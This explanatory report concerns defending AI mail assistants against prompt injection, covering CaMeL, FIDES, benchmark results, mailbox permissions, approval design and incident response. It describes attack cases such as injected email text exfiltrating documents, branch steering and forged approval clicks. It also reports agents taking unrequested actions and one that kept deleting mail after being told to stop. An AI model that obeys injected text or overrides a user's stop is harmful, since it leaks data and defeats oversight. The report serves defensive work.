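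Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model writes a tool call to fetch it. The controller stores the message under the name `$VAR1` and passes only that name back. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, so the controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`. The privileged model writes a reply containing `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary just before showing the reply to the user. If the email contains an instruction to send the tax documents, the only model that reads the instruction has no means of sending them.

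The controller may show the privileged model an answer from the quarantined model only if it can verify the answer, for example by checking that it is a category from a fixed list. A free-text answer could contain another injection.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets mail text through to the privileged model removes the protection. The user still reads text that an attacker may have influenced, which could, for example, persuade them to copy a block of scrambled private data and paste it into a website.

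### Choosing the actions before reading the mail

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including Willison's, that limit what injected text can change:

| Pattern | Rule | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any fetched text | The arguments of those calls, such as the body of an email |
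| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads the text, and the planner handles only variable names | The text stored in the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, and software runs it | The values that the program passes from step to step |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The database query that the prompt produced |

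A user might tell a mail assistant that uses plan-then-execute to send today's schedule to their boss. Before the model sees the calendar, it commits to two tool calls, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. Injected text in an invitation can't add a third call or change the recipient, whose address came from the user's request, but it can still change what the email says.

Map-reduce restricts the attacker further where the task allows it. In one example, a user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to make the model answer yes, which sends the file to the accountants, but a fake invoice would achieve the same thing. The pattern is less useful for summaries, because a summary can't be a yes-or-no answer.

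Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application, including an email and calendar assistant. In one of their sample requests, an attack can succeed even if the assistant follows a fixed plan. The user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. If the sender is an attacker, the plan (read the message, search the mailbox, reply) already contains every step the attacker needs. Hidden text in the message can widen the search and get the model to put the results in the reply as invisible characters.

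### Forwarding Bob's meeting notes with CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") controls the arguments of tool calls as well as the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, identified a gap in the dual-model pattern. The quarantined model can't call tools, but it supplies values for the privileged model's tool calls, such as an email address, and an injection can change those values. Willison (2025) acknowledged the flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* and called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees.

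CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label. Sources record where the value came from, and Readers list who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and decides whether to allow it.

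Take the request "find the meeting notes Bob sent and forward them to the address he gave". Suppose Bob's message has the notes attached and gives the address of Dana, a consultant who needs them. A plan in the style of the published examples would look like this:

```
mail = search_email(sender="Bob", query="meeting notes")
notes = get_attachment(mail)
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Which address does Bob want the notes sent to?",
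    mail, output_schema=EmailStr)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Meeting notes",
    body="Bob asked me to forward these.", attachment=notes)
```

The privileged model writes this from the request alone. It has not seen Bob's message and has no information about Dana.

The interpreter then runs the search and labels the message it finds. It labels Bob's message untrusted because someone other than the user wrote it. Suppose the developer has also decided that only a message's sender and recipients may read it. The attachment gets the same labels as the message.

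Next, the quarantined model reads the message and returns an address. The `EmailStr` setting ensures that the answer has the form of an email address, which leaves no room for a sentence of instructions. An attacker's address has the right form too, however, so the interpreter labels the address as untrusted like the message it came from. Just before the last call, the labels are:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
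|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Attachment to Bob's message (untrusted) | The user and Bob |
| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of Bob's message (untrusted) | The user and Bob |
| Subject and body | The plan, written from the user's request (trusted) | Anyone |

In Willison's account, the policy for sending mail allows a message if the recipient's address is already trusted in the user's settings, and otherwise asks the user. A stricter policy would also require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the notes. Dana is not, so the interpreter asks the user and sends the notes only after the user approves. If Bob had copied Dana on his message, Dana would have been a permitted reader.

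Suppose Bob's message contains a stranger's injected text, perhaps because Bob pasted in part of a web page. If the text is a request for the tax documents, it has no effect, because no line of the plan opens them and the quarantined model can't add one. If the text causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Dana's, the plan runs until the last call, where the policy holds the message because the address is neither trusted nor on the list of readers. The dual-model pattern without labels would have sent the notes to the attacker.

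But the policy treats Dana's address and the attacker's the same way, since both are unfamiliar and came from the same email. CaMeL guarantees that the notes go to neither without approval. It can't determine which address Bob meant, so the user has to.

CaMeL does not stop false statements. If an attacker has changed an account number in the notes, the interpreter will forward the altered notes to Dana once the user approves the address. If the user had asked for a summary, the injected text could have made the quarantined model leave out a decision or invent one without changing any planned tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a quarantined model that drafts a reply could also include a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant.

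Because the plan is a program, software can also check it before it runs. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and tests every route through them against the developer's rules. A rule might forbid sending anything to an address that came from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT would then reject the plan above before anyone opened Bob's message, and return the offending route to the privileged model so that it could write a better plan. This avoids wasted work, but the check can't determine whether the address will be one the user trusts, so Nikolaou and colleagues leave rules that depend on actual values to CaMeL's interpreter.

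### FIDES and information-flow labels

Computer scientists have used labels of this kind since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES, Microsoft's system for AI agents, around two of them. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label gives the set of people who may read it. When an assistant combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, the result is untrusted if either of them was, and its permitted readers are those who could read both:

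$$S_{xy} = S_x \cap S_y.$$

FIDES then applies two basic policies. The assistant may take a consequential action only if both the decision to act and the arguments come from trusted data. It may send data to a set of recipients $R$ only if

$$R \subseteq S,$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted readers. Developers can combine or relax these policies for each tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the body of a message.

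Microsoft's *Information-flow control* illustrates the second policy with a user called Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has written too. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

$$\{\text{Alex, Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex, Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\},$$

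so it can't reply to Marco without approval. Nobody has attacked anyone in this example, but the same check would hold back a reply to an attacker who had got the assistant to search the mailbox for secrets.

FIDES differs from CaMeL mainly in that its planner chooses one step at a time, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan at once. The FIDES planner receives trusted results directly and variable names in place of untrusted ones. It can open a variable and read the text, but from then on its decisions count as untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions.

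The planner can often avoid this by asking a quarantined model a narrow question. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants, and the planner passes these to the calendar tool without reading them. The planner receives only one bit of information from the emails, so a developer may reasonably decide that it can't carry an injection and allow the calendar entry. An attacker can still add a false meeting by emailing a meeting request, because the user asked the assistant to act on such requests.

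The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. Someone who can observe which tools the assistant calls might infer a little about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter guarantee would stop an assistant from writing almost anything public after reading something private.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated accounts with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The percentages are user tasks completed without an attack. The last column counts successful injections, after the researchers had checked the benchmark's verdicts by hand:

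| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| The same assistant with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The zeros depend partly on what counts as an attack. The benchmark's own checks recorded three successes against FIDES with policies, all in Slack. The researchers' corrected counts exclude attacks that the policies permitted, attacks that changed only text, and cases where the benchmark had counted a blocked call as a success. The zeros therefore mean that no attack violated the policies, though attackers may still have influenced text or permitted actions.

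The labels in this test were also unusually good. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack appears in it, so every attack was in a field labeled untrusted. The developer of a real mail assistant doesn't know in advance which fields will contain attacks.

Enforcing the policies lowered FIDES's task completion rate by 4.5 to 16.2 percentage points compared with running FIDES without them. Compared with the unprotected assistant, the rate fell by 16 points for office tasks and about 46 for banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are designed to prevent. In other cases, the model failed to use the variables properly, which a better model helps with. With policies on, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks using o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and 41% using GPT-4o.

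The office tasks matter most for a mail assistant, and on these FIDES with policies compares better with the unprotected assistant under attack than without one. Under attack, it completed 64.0% of the tasks and the unprotected assistant completed 62.8%, so the protection did not reduce task completion.

The CaMeL paper states that its approach "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. When He and colleagues compared CaMeL with their own defense, AttriGuard, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the assistant using it completed about 20% fewer of the user's tasks than an unprotected one. AttriGuard caused a far smaller drop in completed tasks but doesn't guarantee security.

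### Tokens, policies and approvals

CaMeL also used about five times as many tokens as the unprotected assistant in those tests. FIDES needs extra model calls too, because each question to the quarantined model adds a turn. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient, and they expect savings from asking several questions at once. The quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner, because extracting an address is easier than writing a program. It might run on the user's device, so the company that supplies the planner would never receive the user's mail.

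Writing the policies may be the larger burden. Somebody has to decide which addresses the assistant should trust, who may read each document and which tools are consequential, and then keep those decisions up to date. Willison is nervous about any system that requires users to think about this. He wrote that after two decades of work on application security, he still hadn't fully figured out the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service.

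Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison makes these designs look worse than they are. They put the loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo at up to 30%, but such a figure compares a protected assistant that gets no human help with an unprotected one that acts freely. Many real products ask the user to approve every consequential action, so the researchers, most of them at Microsoft, counted approvals.

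With OpenAI's o3-mini, an assistant that asked for approval before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed. FIDES completed about as many tasks with 18.8 approvals. It completed 50.1% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the other assistant.

PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES, raised this to 59.1% by describing the policies to the planner so that it could avoid steps the software would refuse. With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA cut approvals from 36.8 to 19.2 but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% instead of 75.7%.

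Whether labels are worthwhile therefore depends on the alternative. They save work for a company that would otherwise ask its users to approve every email. For someone who now lets an assistant act freely, they provide the guarantee but add interruptions and failed tasks. The approval counts also assume that users approve only legitimate actions.

### Assistants that have to read before they can plan

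The main objection to these designs is that an open-ended assistant can't plan before it has read anything. He et al. describe CaMeL's planning as "static, blind decision-making". If a user says "deal with my inbox", the right actions depend on messages the planner hasn't read.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that this is rare for a mail and calendar assistant. Messages usually determine the details of an action, such as who gets an email, rather than which actions to take. The AgentDojo benchmark gives them some support. Costa and colleagues found that the sequence of tool calls depended on fetched data in only 5% of its office tasks, compared with about 43% in banking and Slack. But people wrote those tasks so that a program could check the answers, and real users may well make vaguer requests, especially as assistants become more capable.

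A planner can also prepare for the requests it might find in an inbox. FIDES could have a quarantined model sort each message into a few permitted kinds of task, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. The assistant would then handle routine mail and leave unusual messages for the user.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents normally have to look at the screen again before every step. Here, the planner writes the entire plan before it sees the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. A quarantined model then looks at the screen, and the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the page shows a cookie banner, determines which branch the agent follows.

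The plans were long, averaging 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run did not use. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, so planning in advance is possible even here, but the agents complete far fewer tasks. The scores also assume that something can pick out the successful attempt, because they count a task as solved if any of a set number of attempts succeeds.

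Preparing branches also lets an attacker influence which one the agent takes, an attack Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". In one test, they put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's website without departing from the plan. A single yes-or-no answer gives an attacker little influence, but a plan with ten such questions in a row can have up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes, and an attacker who can falsify every answer can choose among them.

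A policy on recipients can't help much here, because a click has no recipient. The same click might close a notice or send an email, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues left policies out of their tests for this reason. A mail assistant that calls a mail tool can therefore have stronger protection than one that operates a webmail page on screen.

PRUDENTIA addresses the objection by letting the planner read a message after the user endorses it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action separately. This restores most of the flexibility, but it also lets any injected instructions in that email reach the planner. A user who endorses the email because the ten jobs look sensible also endorses any hidden text in it. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of a screen that would make this clear to future work.

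### Early use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES, which applies these ideas, was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's library for building agents. It comes with a sample email assistant. By default, FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined model. Developers can choose whether it blocks an action that would break a policy or asks the user.

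Microsoft also worked with GitHub, the code-hosting service it owns, to add labels to the server through which AI agents read GitHub's data. When developers turn them on, the server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is a sensible shortcut, although a private repository can also contain text copied from outside. GitHub's command-line assistant can enforce policies based on these labels, but the feature is experimental and covers only some of GitHub's tools.

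Connecting other services to Microsoft's prototype takes more work, because a developer has to specify the structure of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its outputs, and choose or write a policy. Microsoft suggests deriving rough labels from the descriptions tools already have, for example by treating everything from a tool that reaches the open web as untrusted.

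If a developer forgets to label a tool, Agent Framework currently treats the tool's results as trusted and public. An assistant with an unlabelled mail tool would treat the stranger's email as trusted text, and could send the tax documents from that mailbox to anyone without breaking a policy. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

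## Setting permissions, approvals and records for an assistant with mailbox access

Most people who connect an assistant to a mailbox can't retrain its model or rebuild it around CaMeL or FIDES, but they can decide which account it reaches, what it may do there, which actions need a person's approval, and what records to keep. They make the first of these decisions on the consent screen.

### What a mailbox permission grants

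That screen is part of OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The user signs in with Google or Microsoft and accepts a list of permissions. The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that the application presents with every request. The mail service can check whether the token covers sending mail, but not whether the user or a stranger's email prompted the assistant to send it.

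Google and Microsoft both publish lists of these permissions, and they divide the mailbox differently:

| Ability | Gmail | Microsoft 365 |
|---|---|---|
| See subjects and senders, but not the text | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts | `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also allows deletion |
| Send | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
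| Delete | `gmail.modify` (to the trash), or full access (permanently) | `Mail.ReadWrite` |

Gmail has no permission that lets an assistant write drafts without also letting it send them. If a Gmail assistant can only write drafts, its maker left out the sending function, but its access token would still allow sending. Microsoft 365 has separate permissions for drafting and sending. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation of a mail connector, explains that the connector requests `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, so the user has to send each draft from Outlook. An assistant with `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send` can still delete the tax documents, although it can't email them to a stranger.

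`Mail.ReadWrite` also lets an application change the text of a message that has already arrived. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026 such changes will need a separate permission, which only an administrator can grant.

Restricting an assistant to subject lines, the narrowest permission, stops it from leaking the body of a message but can still expose it to prompt injection. Nassi and colleagues put some of their injected text in subject lines.

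No Gmail permission is limited to a single folder, so excluding a folder depends on the connector's own code. A separate mailbox is a firmer boundary. Google's mail and calendar permissions are independent, as the email software company Nylas points out, so an assistant that only schedules meetings needs no access to mail. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can also grant permissions to an application itself rather than on behalf of a signed-in user. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* warns that `Mail.Send` granted this way applies to every mailbox in the organisation unless the administrator restricts it.

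Some connectors request more permissions than the task needs. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the automation tool n8n wanted read-only access, but the sign-in failed unless he accepted every permission. Other users explained that n8n's built-in Gmail connection adds permissions to write and send, and that he would have to set up his own connection.

### Why access outlasts the task

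A user may connect an assistant to sort one afternoon's mail, but its access can continue for years. Many applications request a Microsoft permission called `offline_access`. *Permissions*, a connector's setup guide, gives its description as "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". Affinity, which makes software for managing business contacts, requests it along with permission to read mail and calendars and to send mail. It needs lasting access because it syncs continuously. An assistant that summarises mail on request usually doesn't need it. Google has a few permissions that work only while the user is using an add-on, which is probably closer to what most people think they are agreeing to.

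Stricter rules for granting permissions don't revoke those already granted. In late 2025, Microsoft's default policy began to require an administrator's consent before outside applications could read mail, as *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) had announced. Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) extended this requirement to contacts and tasks. Both changes left existing consents in force, so an assistant that an employee connected in 2024 may still have access that the employee couldn't grant today. An administrator should therefore review existing permissions before adding another assistant. *Mail.ReadBasic*, a reference page on the permission of that name, gives a command that exports all existing permissions.

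### Controls and the harm each limits

| Control | Harm it limits | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Sent, deleted or altered mail | False summaries; leaks through links, images or browsing |
| Drafts without sending | Mail sent in the user's name | The user sends a misleading draft |
| Limits on recipients | Mail to an attacker's address | Leaks to permitted recipients |
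| A separate account | Theft from other mailboxes | Theft from the connected one |
| Excluded folders | Theft of filed documents | Theft of copies elsewhere |
| Ignoring mail and invitations from unknown senders | Most injections from strangers | Injections through known contacts; missed genuine mail |
| No automatic loading of remote content | Leaks through images and previews | The user clicks a link |
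| Memory off, or changed only with approval | Attacks that continue in later sessions | Attacks within one session |
| Activity log | Damage that goes unnoticed | Anything, until somebody reads the log |
| Quick revocation | Further damage after discovery | Misuse of data that has already left |

A control is stronger if the model has no part in enforcing it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail connector mode that lets the assistant file, label and draft messages but gives it no tool for sending them. The company prefers this to a tool that refuses to send, because an attacker could use an injected message to argue against the refusal.

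When sending is on, the Considus connector records where each address appeared. The assistant may write to an address from a message's header, such as the sender's, but not to one that appeared only in the text or an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't reach. This rule stops the assistant from forwarding documents to a third address because an email asked it to. It would also have stopped the assistant from sending Bob's notes to Dana. But it still allows a reply to the stranger, whose address is in the header, so an office with sensitive mail should not rely on this rule alone.

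### What a useful confirmation shows

A person approving an action needs to know more than its name. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains more than totals.

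They propose that a confirmation show the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action with its file and recipient, the combined effect of this step and the earlier ones, and the records that support this description. In the mail example, it would remind the user that they asked only for a summary and state that the assistant is about to send three tax returns to an address from a stranger's email. The surrounding software has to write the confirmation from its own records, because a misled model may also describe its action misleadingly.

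The researchers had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four designs:

| Confirmation | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
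| The same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People clearly made fewer mistakes when they had more information. The advantage of the last design over the full log is less certain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 points better to four points worse. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, and an assistant may ask for that many approvals in a morning.

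### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

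An automated classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6%. A person who clicks through every prompt adds almost nothing to such a classifier. The study supported a product decision Anthropic was announcing. The testers also weren't protecting their own work, so people may do better with their own mail. People might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them.

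Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a situation closer to the mail assistant, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of inbox, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, though no attacker was involved. People who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40.3% of the time. The rate was 32.4% without one of them, a harmless call to the airport that nearly everybody approved. The other six included reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

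Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as deleting or sending. It let through more of the unrequested actions (60.4%) because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved. A "never" rule blocked every action it covered. An office should therefore use "never" for whatever it doesn't need, and keep "ask" for the few actions that somebody will really examine.

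People who tire of prompts can also end up turning approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit or fatigue instead of trust, which makes past approvals a poor basis for granting permissions automatically.

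At the end of October 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An office that relies on a person approving each action should confirm that its settings still require that approval.

### Confirmation policies and forged clicks

Some assistants decide for themselves when to ask for approval. OpenAI guides its agents' decisions with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to pause, for example before a purchase or certain messages. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, using ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or disclosures, fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

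These tests measured unintended actions by the agent itself, not injections. For Sol, most of the gain came from unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%, while data exfiltration fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, the better model, exfiltration was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, so the policy did little against the harm that matters most for a mailbox. The policy is also text that the model reads, so an injection could presumably get the model to skip the confirmation. The Considus connector's confirmation step, which the company calls "a speed bump and not a wall", has a similar weakness, because the assistant itself reports that the user has confirmed a message.

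Even a confirmation outside the model fails if the software can't distinguish the user's click from a forged one. Manifold Security reported the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome to Anthropic in May 2026 and published its findings in July. According to The Hacker News (2026), in the default mode the user still had to click an approval box after a forged click before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the built-in task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. Anthropic had not fixed it by 14 July, seven weeks after the report.

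That flaw let extensions forge the user's request. *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November researchers showed extensions could also forge approvals through Claude Dispatch. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces that Anthropic's browser assistant can now act without approval of each step, and that a classifier checks whether each action is safe and matches the user's request. The classifier may not stop an attack that uses a forged click, because the click supplies the request against which it checks the action. In *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Arntz advised users to remove unneeded extensions and consider disabling the assistant on computers that handle sensitive mail.

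### A configuration for a small office

Suppose a medical practice with two doctors, a manager and a receptionist uses Microsoft 365. It wants an assistant to summarise incoming mail, draft replies and suggest appointment times. A small law office could use nearly the same settings.

The medical practice connects the assistant through a new account that can open only one mailbox, used for suppliers, deliveries and job applications. Patients' mail and test results are kept elsewhere, so an injection can't make the assistant open them. Some patients will still write to the wrong address, and the receptionist has to move those messages out promptly. A law office would keep client matters out of the assistant's mailbox in the same way.

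**Mail permissions.** The assistant has `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, so the receptionist sends every draft from Outlook. An injection could still make the assistant delete mail, so the practice keeps a backup outside the account. Gmail has no permission that allows drafting without sending, so with Gmail the practice would give the assistant read-only access and have the receptionist copy replies from the assistant's window.

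The assistant can read a calendar that shows free and busy times without names, and the receptionist enters the appointments. Because the assistant cannot create events, it cannot leak data through a new one, but it may still suggest a wrong time.

**Unknown senders.** The practice can't ignore mail from strangers, because some of it comes from new suppliers and applicants. Injected text will therefore reach the model by email, and the other settings have to limit its effects. The practice does keep invitations from unknown senders off the calendar.

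**Browsing, remote images, other connectors and memory** are all off. This removes the routes EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used and prevents an injection from persisting in memory. The assistant could still show a harmful link, so staff don't follow links in its answers.

**Approvals.** The assistant can't send, pay or book, so it rarely needs to ask for approval. The receptionist checks the recipient, attachments and figures in each draft. For anything about money, staff open the original email and confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file. A law office would do the same for court deadlines. The receptionist may get used to good drafts and stop checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses planting test cases to detect this and giving a reviewer who misses one a break or a change of task.

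**Records and revocation.** The manager, who doesn't use the assistant, reviews a log of its actions every week. The mail service keeps this log, so the assistant can't edit it. Because the reviews are weekly, the manager might not discover a theft until several days later. The manager also practises disconnecting the assistant once, before it's necessary.

The largest remaining risk is a false summary, since none of these settings prevents the assistant from leaving out an important message. The receptionist therefore still looks through the inbox, which reduces the time the assistant saves.

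If the practice later wants to include patients' mail, it should first check that its contract with the provider covers health data. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the browser assistant is off by default for organisations that have enabled HIPAA, the US rules on health data. Anthropic's HIPAA agreement does not cover the assistant even if the organisation turns it on, and Anthropic recommends against using it on pages with regulated data.

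### How this compares with official guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the NCSC. According to the summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend never giving agents broad access to sensitive data and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Using an assistant on the supplier mailbox roughly fits this advice, but using one on a mailbox of patients' enquiries would not, however carefully the practice configured it.

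The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions, and CyberScoop reports that they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. OpenAI's confirmation policy only partly meets this, because OpenAI's designers write the rules but the model applies them. The guidance also calls for short-lived credentials, which an ordinary mailbox connection with `offline_access` doesn't provide. The practice could come closer to this by disconnecting the assistant whenever it won't be needed for a while.

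A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* notes that the guidance advises starting with lower-risk tasks, as the practice does. The guidance itself, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), suggests considering other solutions for repetitive work. Appointment reminders, for example, need only a template and a timer.

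Writing for the NCSC, David C advises limiting the impact of an attack and not using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable, which leads to much the same settings. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for an assistant that can do more than its task requires, and Manifold applied it to the silent mode in Claude for Chrome. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which predates these assistants, includes least privilege and audit records. None of this guidance specifies which Gmail or Microsoft permission a practice should choose.

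### After a suspected injection

The first step in stopping an assistant is to revoke its access in the Google or Microsoft account, rather than tell it to stop. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her real mail even though she had told it to confirm first, and continued when she told it to stop. Revoking access doesn't retrieve data that has already left the account or delete copies the assistant's provider has stored.

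Staff should then save the suspicious message with its full headers, the conversation with the assistant, and the logs before cleaning up. Deleting the email at once would destroy the best clue to what the attacker wanted. Staff shouldn't ask another assistant to analyse the email unless that assistant has no tools and no access to private data.

Next, they check the sent, draft and deleted mail, new filters and forwarding rules, calendar events and who can see them, shared files, and the assistant's memory. If the assistant could browse the web, the office's own network records may show nothing, as with ShadowLeak, so someone should ask the provider for its logs.

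The messages the assistant could read matter as much as its visible actions. If it had access to a message with a password or a reset link, the office should change the password for that account. If it sent anything, the office should warn the recipients by phone or from another account, because their assistants may have read the message too. If payment details were involved, the office should contact the bank first. If patients' or clients' data was lost, the legal period for reporting the loss may already have begun.

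Before reconnecting the assistant, staff should remove the malicious message from the mailbox and any entry it left in the assistant's memory, since either could restart the attack. They should also not restore any permissions that the logs show the assistant never used.

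## Reporting, fixing and publishing prompt-injection flaws

An office that has contained an injection attack still has the malicious email, and other customers of the same assistant may soon receive a similar one. The office can't repair the assistant and may not know who can, because a mail assistant often combines one company's model, another's framework and a third's application with the office's own settings.

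| Party | What it can fix | What it can't fix alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How often the model follows injected text | What an application lets the model do | OpenAI's training against GPT-Red |
| Framework maintainer | Unsafe code between the model and its tools | The permissions that developers grant | LangChain's repair of its serialization functions |
| Application vendor | Tools, outgoing routes, filters and confirmations | A model that another company makes | Microsoft's changes to Copilot after EchoLeak |
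| Deployer, here the office | Accounts, permissions and the installed version | The vendor's code | Withholding `Mail.Send` |

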